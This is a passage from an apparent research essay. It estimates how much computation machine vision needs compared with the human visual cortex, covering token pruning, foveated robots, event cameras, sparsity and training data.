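The encoder's figure is about 800 times EfficientNet-B2's, a ratio close to Carlsmith's highest guess for k. The full model's figure is 200,000 times EfficientNet-B2's, far beyond anything he considered. But most of the full model serves purposes other than vision, since the same parameters are also used to write software and answer questions about law and finance. The encoder alone can't solve a puzzle, and the language model probably does some of the work of tracing a line or counting blocks. For still pictures of this size, current systems therefore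 use between 10¹³ and 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for vision.

This range doesn't include the reasoning that such models generate before they answer. Kimi K3 uses about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token of reasoning, so 10,000 tokens take about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, ten times as much as processing the picture. If a person spends 20 seconds on the same puzzle, their visual cortex would use 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP by the mechanistic estimate. On these made-up but plausible assumptions, the model's total is near the low end of the range for the visual cortex.

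Even if a model uses a lot of computation, the task may not need that much. A table from Alibaba Cloud includes three open models whose names indicate how many parameters they activate.

| Model | Active parameters | BabyVision score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 22 billion | 22.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32 billion | 36.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 17 billion | 43.3% or 52.3%, depending on the set-up |

The smallest of the three models did best, scoring about twice as high as the older Qwen3-VL. It may have generated more reasoning text, so it could have used more total computation per puzzle. But it uses less computation per token than the other two, so too little computation per token can't explain their lower scores.

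### How much of the picture has to be sharp

These figures all depend on the size of the picture, so selective sampling affects the estimate. A picture 512 pixels wide covers only about 5 degrees at the fovea's limit of 94 pixels per degree. The same picture stretched across the whole visual field would have fewer than 3 pixels per degree.

The post about CoAtNet-7 raises this problem and compares the network's quarter of a million pixels with the retina's 120 million rods, the photoreceptors used in dim light. Raising the resolution to match would multiply the computation by about 460. But the rods' signals pass through the same million fibres as everything else, so the number of rods greatly overstates the detail that reaches the brain. Using Carlsmith's comparison with the fibres instead would multiply CoAtNet-7's computation by only about 4.

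The earlier calculations for the eye give two more possibilities. A machine with a fovea would take about 8 million samples at each fixation, while a camera equally sharp everywhere would take 340 million. With Kimi K3's encoder and 256-sample patches, they would need the following amounts of computation at ten pictures a second.

| Picture | Tokens | Encoder alone | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
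| 512 by 512 pixels | 1,024 | 8 × 10¹² FLOP/s | 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
| Sharp only at the fovea | 31,000 | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 6.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s |
| Sharp everywhere | 1.3 million | 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

Sampling the way the eye does reduces the computation in either column by a factor of about 40, and the reduction would be larger if the system compared tokens with one another. An estimate based on small photographs assumes that a machine needs only a thirtieth of the samples the eye takes. This is reasonable for naming the object in the middle of a photograph, but much less so for a woman at the kerb who has to notice a cyclist approaching from the side.

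Assuming that vision needs only part of the image lowers these estimates by one to three orders of magnitude, depending on which rows one compares. The encoder fully processes every token it receives, so none of this reduction comes from skipped computation. Systems that drop unimportant tokens could reduce the computation further.

### Do larger networks see more as people do?

A functional estimate that scales a network up to the visual cortex assumes the two do similar work. If networks became more like the cortex as they grew, this assumption would become safer over time, and the size at which they matched the cortex would itself be an estimate of the computation required. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, tested whether they do by training over 600 networks of different designs and sizes.

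They measured similarity in two ways. For neurons, they checked how well each network's internal activity predicted recordings from V1, V2, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys. For behaviour, they compared which objects the networks and primates confused with one another in 240 pictures. A score of 1 is the highest that the noise in the data allows. The results followed two curves:

- **Behaviour:** S = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)
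- **Neurons:** S = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

S is the similarity score, and C is the computation used to train the network, in units of 10¹³ FLOP.

| Training computation | Similarity to behaviour | Similarity to neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 10²² FLOP | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.73 | 0.47 |

As training computation grows, similarity to behaviour keeps rising, while similarity to neurons levels off at about 0.48. Networks trained without labels followed the same pattern. Halving the remaining gap in the behaviour score takes about 100,000 times as much training computation. Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that extra computation is best used mostly to train on more pictures, with the number of parameters growing only as training computation to the power 0.3. A 100,000-fold increase in training computation would then mean a network about 30 times as large, which would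 take very roughly 30 times as much computation to run. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested.

Linsley and colleagues report that networks got better at predicting the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex until they reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, when the best explained around half of the variation. More accurate networks did worse. EVA-02, a network from 2023 that labels ImageNet photographs more accurately than people, predicted the responses no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

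The two results differ partly because Gokce and Schrimpf trained their networks from scratch on a few standard image collections, while Linsley and colleagues used networks that were already trained, many of them on huge amounts of internet material. Both studies are evidence against the idea that making networks larger will eventually reproduce the visual cortex.

The studies also reach different conclusions about behaviour because they measure different things. Linsley and colleagues asked people to mark the parts of a picture that mattered for recognizing the object, then worked out which pixels most affected each network's decision. As networks became more accurate, these pixels matched the marked parts less closely. The networks had learned to use backgrounds, textures and watermarks. Networks can therefore come to make more of the same mistakes as people while relying on different parts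 of the picture.

People seem to depend on a few critical features to recognize objects. In an earlier experiment that Linsley and colleagues describe, removing a few pixels could suddenly make an object unrecognizable to people, but networks' recognition did not drop as sharply. This fits the idea that human vision extracts useful features and ignores much of the rest, though finding those features still takes computation.

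None of this is a serious problem for estimating how much computation is enough to match people on visual tasks, since a machine may use any method that works. But it is a problem for Carlsmith's s. The most accurate networks are the best evidence of how much computation human-level recognition takes, but they also resemble the cortex least, so it is hardest to say what part of the cortex they replace.

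Human-like vision may not need a larger network, though. Linsley and colleagues also trained networks to label pictures while relying on the same regions as people. Those networks became significantly better at predicting the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, and their decisions became more like people's. Because this method changes only how a network learns, the finished network takes no more computation to run.

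## Do machines that process less of the image need less computation?

The networks behind those estimates process every patch of the picture they receive. John Tsotsos, a computer scientist at York University, has long argued that vision in general can't work this way. In *Analyzing vision at the complexity level* (1990), he argued that unrestricted visual search is intractable, because the time it takes grows impractically fast as images get larger. People search scenes with little trouble, so he concluded that the brain must be solving an easier version of the problem.

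### Why unrestricted search is so hard

The argument rests on a proof in Tsotsos's 1989 paper *The Complexity of Perceptual Search Tasks*. The proof concerns a program that must find out whether any set of pixels in an image matches a target. The program can quickly test a particular set, but it can't use knowledge of the target to decide which sets to test. An image with P pixels contains 2^P sets, so an image of only 100 pixels contains about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Tsotsos proved that this problem is NP-complete. In the worst case, the computation required by every known method for such problems grows explosively with the size of the input.

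Knowing something about the target reduces the computation a search needs. Tsotsos (2017), in *Complexity Level Analysis Revisited*, gives the example of looking for a hexagon in a sky of 100 stars. Because a hexagon has six corners, a program needs to test only groups of six stars, about 1.2 billion in all. The 1989 paper shows that when the task guides the search, the time grows only in proportion to the number of items in the picture. According to *The Search Image Hypothesis in Animal behavior*, animals often search this way too, because many of the problems they face in nature involve a particular target.

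For the unrestricted problem, Tsotsos starts from a worst-case cost of

P² × 2^P × 2^M

where M is the number of kinds of feature, such as colour and texture. He then reduces it in steps. Most objects occupy a single region, so a system can test local regions of every size instead of every possible set of pixels. This replaces 2^P with P^1.5, which is 1,000 for the 100-pixel image. A pyramid, which represents the image in layers of decreasing resolution, reduces the number of places to search. The system can also select which regions to examine and ignore features that don't matter for the task, which lowers M to a smaller number M′. The cost falls to P^3.5 × 2^M′ or less.

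In 1991 Paul Kube pointed out that some methods solve the original problem without exponential growth, though not always exactly. Tsotsos accepted this but replied that those methods rely on steps with no counterpart in the brain and don't match the time people take. He acknowledged that ruling them out is a non-standard use of complexity theory. There is no reason to rule them out for a machine.

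Image-recognition networks also process a whole photograph in a fixed number of operations. They don't solve Tsotsos's problem, because they have learned in advance what their targets look like and they sometimes make mistakes. But convolutional networks use local regions and layers of decreasing resolution, as he recommends. In his calculation, restricting the search to local regions removes the exponential growth with the number of pixels. Selecting among those regions only reduces a computation that is already manageable. His argument is therefore a good reason to expect any visual system to use hierarchy and knowledge of the task, but it only weakly supports the idea that a machine must skip part of the image.

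Tsotsos told Quanta Magazine (2019) that with infinite computing power and memory he probably wouldn't need to "sparsify anything". He still thought machines might have to borrow from human vision for harder tasks, such as examining an object from several angles. When computing power is limited, the value of skipping parts of the image depends on how much computation it saves, which researchers have to measure.

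### What each image token costs

Most recent vision systems are transformers, which process image tokens in a series of similar layers. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) counts the operations in one layer. For n tokens, each a list of d numbers, they are:

| Step | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Compute three new lists of numbers from each token | 6nd² |
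| Compare every token with every other | 2n²d |
| Mix the tokens according to those comparisons | 2n²d |
| Transform each mixed token | 2nd² |
| Pass each token through a small two-layer network | 16nd² |
| Total | 24nd² + 4n²d |

Suppose d is 1,024 and a program cuts the number of tokens from 576 to 144.

- **576 tokens:** 1.45 × 10¹⁰ + 0.14 × 10¹⁰ = 1.59 × 10¹⁰ FLOP
- **144 tokens:** 3.62 × 10⁹ + 0.08 × 10⁹ = 3.71 × 10⁹ FLOP

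The layer needs about 4.3 times less computation. The saving is slightly more than fourfold because the comparisons between tokens fall sixteenfold.

With 576 tokens, comparing tokens with each other takes less than a tenth of the computation. It takes more than everything else combined once n exceeds 6d, which is 6,144 tokens here. Dropping tokens can therefore save much more computation when pictures are very detailed. By the earlier calculation, a picture that is sharp only at the fovea needs about 31,000 tokens, and one that is sharp everywhere needs 1.3 million. In a layer of this width, the second would take about 1,500 times as much computation as the first, although it has only about 40 times as many tokens. Engineers can avoid most of the larger picture's computation by comparing tokens only within small windows, and the saving then falls back towards 40-fold.

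### Dropping and merging tokens

Programs that drop tokens differ in how they choose which to keep. FastV, an early method, keeps the tokens that the model gives the most weight when it mixes them. DivPrune starts with the token least like the average and repeatedly adds the one most different from those already chosen. Other methods merge similar tokens.

Moderate cuts in the number of image tokens do little harm to performance. *Focus-then-Context* (2026) compares several methods for reducing tokens on a model that normally uses 576 per image. Using 192 tokens instead reduces the computation for image tokens to about a third, by the formula above. Most methods still kept 98% to 99% of the model's average score, though FastV kept only 90%. Another method, *VPRune* (2026), kept 98.1% of performance after dropping 40% of the tokens and 94.9% after dropping 70%.

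But these methods may not be choosing tokens very well. *Are We Using the Right Benchmark* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared four of them with simply shrinking the picture before the model receives it, using Qwen2-VL-7B on eight popular tests. With 75% fewer tokens, shrinking kept 91% of the average score, while the best of the four methods kept 85%. With 99% fewer, shrinking kept 55% and the best method 47%. *Nüwa* (2026) similarly found that simple averaging did best among the pruning approaches it compared, probably because averaging preserves some of the picture's spatial structure.

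Shrinking the image works well partly because many test questions don't require fine detail. Liao and colleagues split the questions into those the model could still answer from a shrunken image and those it could not. With 75% fewer tokens, the four methods scored about 85% on the first group and about 50% on the second. A method can therefore have a high average score but lose a lot of accuracy on the questions that need detail.

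### Which tasks survive

Differences between tasks are clearest when a model keeps very few tokens. In *Glance, then Select*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with only 5% of its image tokens. Their system, Glance-ETD, uses the question to decide which parts of the picture to keep, and they also trained the model to work with fewer tokens.

| Task | All tokens | 5%, DivPrune | 5%, Glance-ETD |
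|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about details in 4K pictures | 78.0 | 73.4 | 78.5 |
| Saying whether an object is present | 89.9 | 77.4 | 88.2 |
| Questions about objects and their relations | 60.0 | 45.3 | 54.7 |
| Reading text in photographs | 80.5 | 49.2 | 76.3 |
| Questions about documents | 94.6 | 32.1 | 82.6 |
| Questions about infographics | 79.4 | 21.7 | 48.1 |

Across 14 tests, Glance-ETD kept 91.6% of the full model's performance. It lost almost nothing on questions about one object or one small detail, but it lost 39% of its score on infographics, where the answer may depend on several pieces of small text. When Liao and colleagues shrank pictures so that they used a sixteenth as many tokens, accuracy on charts fell from 81.6% to 12.7%, while accuracy at judging whether an object was present fell only from 88.4% to 79.5%.

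Counting and comparing objects pose a different problem because the model needs several parts of the picture at once. Wang, Zhao and colleagues note that keeping only the tokens that seem relevant loses the context needed for counting. *Representation Dynamics Reveal Semantic Saliency and Similarity for Visual Token Pruning* (2026) describes two failures when a model kept 11% of the tokens. In one, the kept tokens barely covered some bananas beneath a microwave. In the other, the model couldn't tell the colours of two objects apart, even though it had some tokens from both.

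A model may also need different parts of the picture at different stages of working towards an answer. *Why and When Visual Token Pruning Fails?* (2026) traces failures at visual reasoning to this shift, because the program has already thrown away tokens that seemed unimportant at the start. Accuracy alone may not reveal what was lost, since *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that pruned inputs that give similar accuracy can cover very different parts of the picture.

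A network can still read text after heavily compressing an image of it, if engineers design and train the network to do so. *DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) describes a system that cuts an image of a page, 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, into 4,096 patches and compresses them into 256 tokens. When a page had fewer than ten text tokens (words or parts of words) for each image token, the system read it with 97% precision. At twenty text tokens for each image token, precision fell to about 60%.

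This compression happens partway through the encoder. An 80-million-parameter network first processes all 4,096 patches, and a 300-million-parameter network then processes the 256 tokens. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the two networks take about 6.6 × 10¹¹ and 1.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP. The 16-fold reduction in tokens cuts the encoder's computation only almost fourfold, compared with running both networks on 4,096 tokens, but it also leaves the language model that follows with far fewer tokens to process.

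The limit can be abrupt. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) follows one example as the text on the page gets longer, with the same 256-token setting. The output was almost perfect at 2,500 text tokens, began with an invented half-sentence at 3,000, and was entirely invented by 3,500. A person would usually know if the text on a page was too small to read.

### The cost of deciding what to ignore

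Like the million-pixel machine described earlier, any such system has to process some of the image to find out which parts it can ignore. If choosing takes a fraction s of the original computation and processing the chosen parts takes a fraction a, then

saving = 1 / (a + s)

With a at 5%, the saving is tenfold if s is also 5%, but less than twofold if s is 50%.

Dropping tokens after the encoder is much like the second case. Qwen3.5-4B takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to process a 4K image and a question. Dropping 95% of the tokens after the encoder reduces this only to 3.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, because the encoder has already processed about 50,000 patches.

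Glance-ETD makes its first choice earlier. It shrinks the picture to a quarter of the patches and encodes this coarse version. A small network with 1.9 million parameters then reads the result together with the question and picks the most relevant quarter of the picture, which the encoder processes again at full resolution. Each pass handles a quarter of the original patches and makes a sixteenth as many comparisons between them. Comparisons account for 89% of the original encoder's work, so the two passes together take

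2 × (0.11 × 1/4 + 0.89 × 1/16) ≈ 0.17

of the original computation, or about a sixth. Half of this goes on the coarse look, which also supplies the tokens for the parts that the system doesn't revisit.

Total computation falls to 6.5 × 10¹³ FLOP, a 7.4-fold reduction, with no loss of accuracy on these pictures. The comparison slightly favours Glance-ETD, because the full model did not get the same extra training. On small pictures, where the encoder takes little of the time, Glance-ETD was slightly slower than the full model.

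Better choices of tokens are possible, but finding them takes a lot of computation. In *How Much Can We Prune?*, Cho, Borse and colleagues (2026) had a frontier model write about 34 questions and answers for each picture. Their program then chose tokens one at a time, adding whichever most improved a smaller model's answers. They tested the chosen sets on other questions. Across 180 pictures, keeping 20% of the tokens preserved 93% of performance on average, compared with 83% for the best existing method. Much of the loss in other systems therefore comes from choosing the wrong tokens rather than keeping too few.

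But the search took about half an hour per picture on an H100, a leading AI chip from 2022. At roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that is up to 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Running a 4-billion-parameter model once on 1,000 image tokens takes about 8 × 10¹² FLOP, so finding the good tokens took on the order of 100,000 times as much computation as processing all of them. Cho and colleagues intended the search as a demonstration of what is possible, not as a practical method, and a network might learn to imitate its choices with little computation.

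Removing the wrong parts of an image can also make the model fail. *Script* (2025) describes some failures in which the program removed the crucial evidence and the language model could not recover it, whereas a person who looks in the wrong place can look again.

### Networks that choose where to look

*Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes AdaptiveNN, a system that can also look at an image more than once. It starts with a coarse view of the whole image. One part of the network then chooses a small square to examine in detail, and a larger network extracts features from it and adds them to what the system has found so far. Another part predicts how much a further look would improve the answer, and the system stops if the expected improvement is below a set threshold.

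Training rewards the system for looks that reduce its error, so it learns where to look from the correct answers alone. Wang, Yue and colleagues compared it with ordinary networks of the same type at equal accuracy.

| Task | Ordinary network (billion FLOP per image) | AdaptiveNN | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, with the network DeiT-S | 15.5 | 2.86 | 5.4-fold |
| ImageNet photographs, with ResNet-50 | 12.1 | 3.37 | 3.6-fold |
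| Traffic signs in road scenes | 76 | 2.7 | 28-fold |

On six tests that required telling similar things apart, such as species of birds, processing less of the image cut computation by a factor of about six to eight. For controlling a simulated robot, the factor was 4.4 to 5.9. The saving is largest for traffic signs because a sign fills a tiny part of a road scene, whereas photographers usually put the subject of an ImageNet picture in the middle.

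The savings on ImageNet depend on the network used for comparison. The ordinary DeiT-S and ResNet-50 needed 15.5 and 12.1 billion FLOP to reach their highest accuracy. EfficientNet-B2, the network in Carlsmith's estimate, processes the whole photograph with about a billion FLOP, and its accuracy is between theirs. A more efficient design can therefore save as much computation as choosing where to look. Engineers could presumably combine the two approaches, but the savings might not multiply, since an efficient network has less computation to remove.

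### Robots with a simulated fovea

A machine can also learn from people where to look. In *Look, Focus, Act*, Chuang, Zou and colleagues (2025) recorded a person's eye movements while the person controlled a two-armed robot through a virtual-reality headset. They trained the robot to predict where the person would look and to copy the person's actions. The robot's encoder covers the area around the predicted point of gaze with small patches and the surroundings with larger ones. It uses 20 tokens, compared with 324 for a uniformly sharp image.

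The encoder's computation fell 16-fold, from about 30 billion to 1.8 billion FLOP per image. The time to produce an action fell only about threefold, because the robot also has to predict the gaze and run the network that plans its movements.

Chuang and colleagues also tested a robot that used 20 large patches of equal size. The table shows average success rates across six simulated tasks, such as threading a needle, for robots whose encoders had already been trained on photographs.

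| Picture | Tokens | Success | Success with distracting objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp everywhere | 324 | 70% | 45% |
| Coarse everywhere | 20 | 66% | 36% |
| Sharp at the predicted gaze | 20 | 74% | 51% |

When there were no distractions, results with the coarse picture were nearly as good as with the sharp one, so most of these tasks needed little detail. The fovea was more useful in cluttered scenes. In two tasks with a real robot and 50 attempts per condition, the fovea made little difference. The robot dropped a ball through a hoop in 62% of attempts with the fovea and 64% without it, and inserted a toothbrush into a hole in 18% with it and 24% without it.

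A second version of the robot, which predicted its next point of gaze and its movements together, hung a package on a small hook in only 30% of attempts, compared with 68% for the robot with a uniformly sharp picture. The robot faced the same circularity here, since it had to find the hook before it could look at it, but the larger patches away from its point of gaze blurred the hook.

### Cameras that report only changes

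A machine can also process only the parts of the image that have changed. In an event camera, each pixel sends a signal only when its brightness has changed by a set proportion. An ordinary million-pixel camera running at 30 frames a second delivers 30 million pixel values a second, even if nothing moves. An event camera on a lamp post might send only a million signals a second as the bus and the cyclist pass.

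The choice takes almost no computation because it is made separately at each pixel, without identifying what is in the picture. It is also crude. A parked car produces no signals, so the system has to keep a record of it. If the camera moves, as it would on a robot, edges all over the scene produce signals and much of the saving disappears.

In 2024 Daniel Gehrig and Davide Scaramuzza combined an event camera with an ordinary camera that took 20 frames a second. Their system detected road users as quickly as a camera taking 5,000 frames a second would allow, with no loss of accuracy, but used only as much bandwidth as a camera taking 45. How much computation this saves depends on the network, because one that collects the event camera's signals into ordinary frames and processes every pixel saves none.

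### Why scattered zeros save little on ordinary chips

Artificial networks have sparse activity too. Many older ones set every negative result to zero, and multiplying by zero adds nothing to the next layer. Skipping these multiplications would reduce computation 2- to 50-fold without changing the answer, according to the figures Carlsmith cites.

Graphics chips can rarely do this, because they multiply whole blocks of numbers at a time and can skip a block only if everything in it is zero. Suppose 90% of the values are zero and they are scattered at random. The chance that a block of 16 contains only zeros is

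0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.19

so skipping empty blocks reduces the work by a factor of only 1.2, instead of 10. In a block of 256 values, the chance is about 2 in a trillion. A program could store and fetch only the nonzero values, but it would then have to keep track of where each one belongs, and this can take longer than multiplying by the zeros.

Zeros are more useful when they follow a regular pattern. Since 2020, Nvidia's AI chips have been able to skip two out of every four parameters if engineers set those two to zero in advance, which at most doubles the speed. Removing whole tokens is even more effective, because the remaining tokens form a smaller block with no gaps. Networks can also skip whole groups of parameters. DeepSeek-OCR's language model has 3 billion parameters but uses about 570 million for each token, because it sends each token to 6 of its 64 specialized parts and to 2 shared ones.

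Event-driven chips, such as Intel's Loihi, work more like neurons. Each unit sends a message only when it is active, and the receiving units compute only when a message arrives. Computation is therefore roughly proportional to activity, even when the active units are scattered. These chips lack the efficiency of multiplying large blocks of numbers, so they are useful mainly when activity is very low.

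Even removing whole tokens reduces time less than it reduces computation. Glance-ETD used 7.4 times fewer FLOP on 4K pictures but began its answer only 3.1 times sooner.

### How large a saving has been shown

Selective processing has mostly cut computation by a factor of three to eight at roughly equal performance, in tests on photographs of single objects, simulated robot control and questions about details in large pictures. The largest saving for a complete system is 28-fold, on traffic signs. The 16-fold saving from the simulated fovea covers only the encoder. On dense documents and infographics, Glance-ETD falls well short of equal performance when it uses 5% of the tokens.

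These factors should not be multiplied by the 40-fold saving that the eye gets from its fovea. AdaptiveNN and the robots save computation largely the way the eye does, so they would save less if they started with an image that was already coarse away from the point of gaze.

A machine with human-like vision would also have to handle both easy and difficult images. Suppose nine images in ten need a tenth of the full computation and the last needs all of it. The average cost is then

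0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19

of the full amount, a saving of about fivefold. But if the machine has to deal with the difficult image as quickly as the others, it still needs a processor fast enough for the full computation. It can manage with a slower one only if it can take longer over difficult images, as people do when they look at something twice.

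## How much computation does learning to see require?

AdaptiveNN had to be trained to choose where to look before it could save any computation, and the figures so far don't include that training. A trained network processes an image once and gives its answer. During training, a program also has to compare the answer with the right one, work out how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjust every parameter. Working backwards through the network to find those contributions takes about twice as much computation as producing the answer, so each training example takes about three times as much as running the network once. Most of the computation in training comes from repetition, because each adjustment is tiny and the network needs a great many examples.

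Training ResNet-152 took about a billion times as much computation as running it on one image. If processing an image during training takes three times as much computation as running the network on it, that is enough to process about 330 million images, which would mean each of ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training pictures was used about 250 times. Carlsmith heavily rounds the figures behind the billionfold ratio, so the true numbers could be a few times higher or lower. At ten images a second, the network would have to run for about three years to use as much computation as its training did.

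Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a more recent network, BabyZWM, on video from cameras that young children wore on their heads. Each training example is a pair of frames, the second taken 0.15 to 0.45 seconds after the first. The network receives the whole first frame and 10% of the patches in the second, and it has to predict the rest. A frame has 1,024 patches, so the network receives about 1,126 in all. The larger version has a billion parameters. If it spends computation only on the patches it receives, it needs

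- **To run on one pair:** 2 × 10⁹ × 1,126 ≈ 2.3 × 10¹² FLOP
- **To train on one pair:** 3 × 2.3 × 10¹² ≈ 7 × 10¹² FLOP

Taking one pair from each second of the 868 hours of video would give 3.1 million pairs. A single pass through them would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 9 million times as much as running the network once. With 30 pairs from each second, a single pass would take about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

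### Two counts of what a child takes in

Estimates of how much visual data a child learns from differ by a factor of more than a million. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who chairs the company AMI Labs, counts everything that the optic nerves carry. In an interview reported in November 2026 by the Chinese news site IT之家, in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, he put this at about 2 megabytes per second. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, which gives

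2 × 10⁶ × 16,000 × 3,600 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

LeCun rounds this to 100 terabytes. He says nearly all the public text on the internet comes to about the same amount, and concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

LeCun has used higher figures in the past. Business Today's *‘Humans get a lot smarter than that’* quotes a post in which he assumed 10 bytes per second for each of 2 million fibres, or 20 megabytes per second in total. He gave the same rate in 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, and put the total at 10¹⁵ bytes by age four, which was 50 times his figure at the time for a language model's training text.

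The lower rate has better support. Koch and colleagues' guinea pig recordings, scaled up to two human eyes, give about 2.2 megabytes per second. The higher rate is close to the upper limit that Zheng and Meister calculated for strong stimuli. At the lower rate, a four-year-old has received about as much data as a large language model.

Zheng and Meister count only what a person perceives and can remember. Someone who took in information at the 10 bit/s they estimate, for 100 years without sleeping, would acquire about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. The genome could add at most 0.8 gigabytes. They estimate that the brain's synapses could store 50 terabytes, about 10,000 times as much as a person would ever need to store.

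LeCun's 100 terabytes can't be compared directly with these 4 gigabytes, because his figure covers four years and the other covers a hundred. Over LeCun's 16,000 hours, 10 bit/s comes to 72 megabytes. His figure is about 1.6 million times as large.

### What the two counts leave out

LeCun's total isn't adjusted for repetition. A child sees the same kitchen every day, and one moment in it looks much like the next. Video compression removes some of this redundancy but leaves most of the gap. At 5 million bit/s, the rate of a high-definition stream, 16,000 hours of video would still take up 36 terabytes.

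Much of what remains is detail that nobody needs to learn, such as the exact pattern of fibres in a carpet. LeCun himself argues in an interview, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), that a learning system should discard the details it can't predict. If he is right, a child has to retain far less than 100 terabytes.

But repetition can also help a child learn. As a bus drives past, the parts of its image move together while the shops behind it stay still. A second view a moment later adds few bits to the first, but comparing the two shows which parts belong to the bus. LeCun argues that more can be learned from video than from text, partly because video is redundant.

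Zheng and Meister's total leaves out anything people learn without being aware of it. Citing the kittens raised among stripes, they argue that such learning adds only a few bits. They also say that images have similar statistics all over the visual field, so the brain can use the same circuits everywhere instead of learning each location separately.

This is a good argument about how much a learner has to store, but not about how much it has to examine. It takes about a thousand tosses to be reasonably sure whether a coin lands heads 50% or 55% of the time, even though the answer is a single bit. Similarly, a kitten may need to see thousands of edges to learn which angles are common. A child could therefore learn from most of LeCun's 100 terabytes and still store only a tiny fraction of it.

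### Networks that learn from a child's view

Researchers can test how much a network can learn from what a child sees by training it on video from head-mounted cameras. In the SAYCam project, three children wore cameras for about two hours a week. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) describes training a model on 194 hours of video from one of them, recorded between the ages of 6 and 30 months. Using LeCun's figure of 4,000 waking hours a year, that is about 2% of the child's waking time over that period.

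Early results suggested that machines need far more visual experience than people do. Self-supervised algorithms learn from images without labels, as children mostly do. Orhan (2021), in *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need*, estimated that these algorithms would need a million to a billion years of visual experience to match people on ImageNet.

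Two years later, Orhan (2023), in *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity*, reached a very different estimate by increasing the network's size and the image resolution as well as the amount of video. Only about 10% of the 4,971 hours of video came from children. Most came from adults wearing head-mounted cameras, and some came from films. Orhan sampled one frame per second, hid 80% of each frame's patches, and trained the network to fill them in. The network then learned ImageNet's category names from about 1% or 2% of the labelled pictures.

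Orhan trained 78 networks of different sizes on different amounts of video and fitted a formula to their accuracy. The table gives the result for the largest network and two projections from the formula. Accuracy is the share of pictures for which the right label was among five guesses. The last column roughly estimates the computation for one pass through the video. It excludes the comparisons between tokens and the part of the system that fills in the hidden patches.

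| Hours of video | Parameters | Picture size | Accuracy, 1% of labels | Accuracy, 2% of labels | FLOP per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,971 (measured) | 633 million | 476 by 476 | 59.8% | 71.4% | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10,000 (projected) | 1.3 billion | 672 by 672 | 71.8% | 83.1% | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |
| 20,000 (projected) | 2.5 billion | 952 by 952 | 83.5% | 93.6% | 10²¹ |

Orhan takes 90% as the lower limit of human performance, so only the last projection reaches it, and only with the larger set of labels. Orhan equates 20,000 hours with 2.3 years, but this counts time asleep. A small child would need about five years to be awake that long.

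People's advantage is larger on altered pictures. The largest network labelled 39% of them correctly, compared with 72.3% for people. According to the formula, 25 times as much video, with 25 times as many parameters and pixels, would raise the network's score only to 70.6%. That much video is equivalent to more than 20 years of an adult's waking life. These are long extrapolations from the measurements, so they show only that human-like amounts of experience might be enough.

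The results show that more computation per example can make up for less data. With the smallest network and the lowest resolution, Orhan's formula gives a requirement of 1 million to 100 million years of data. Larger networks and sharper images reduce this to a few years, but they require more computation per frame.

The projected computation is not large compared with estimates for the brain. The mechanistic estimate for an adult's visual cortex during a busy scene, which is meant to include learning, was 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If a child's visual cortex computed at the same rate, it would use 3 × 10²¹ to 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 16,000 waking hours. One training pass in the 20,000-hour projection would take about a third of the lower figure, though training usually involves many passes.

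### What later experiments found

The 2026 experiments used less than a fifth as much video as Orhan's largest network, so they don't test Orhan's projections, but they show that some visual skills can develop from much less experience.

Aw and colleagues trained BabyZWM on recordings from 34 children, aged from about five months to five years, then tested it without further training. To outline an object, for example, their program moves one patch of it and checks which other parts of the picture the network predicts will move too. Given a pair of images like those from two eyes, BabyZWM identified which of two points was farther away with more than 90% accuracy. It outlined objects about as well as some networks trained on a large labelled collection of images, though not as well as the best one. A version trained on only 132 hours of recordings from one child did about as well on most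 tasks.

At 10 bit/s, 132 hours would provide about 0.6 megabytes, the size of three uncompressed BabyZWM frames. Nobody would expect a network to learn depth and motion from three frames, so the bits a person can report are a poor guide to how much data this kind of learning needs.

BabyZWM doesn't learn the names of objects. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) tried to teach networks words from 863 hours of similar video, including 673 hours of speech. Both types of network scored near chance on tests of matching words and sentences to pictures. When they trained the same types on a similar number of captioned pictures, the networks came close to CLIP, a system trained on pictures and text from the web.

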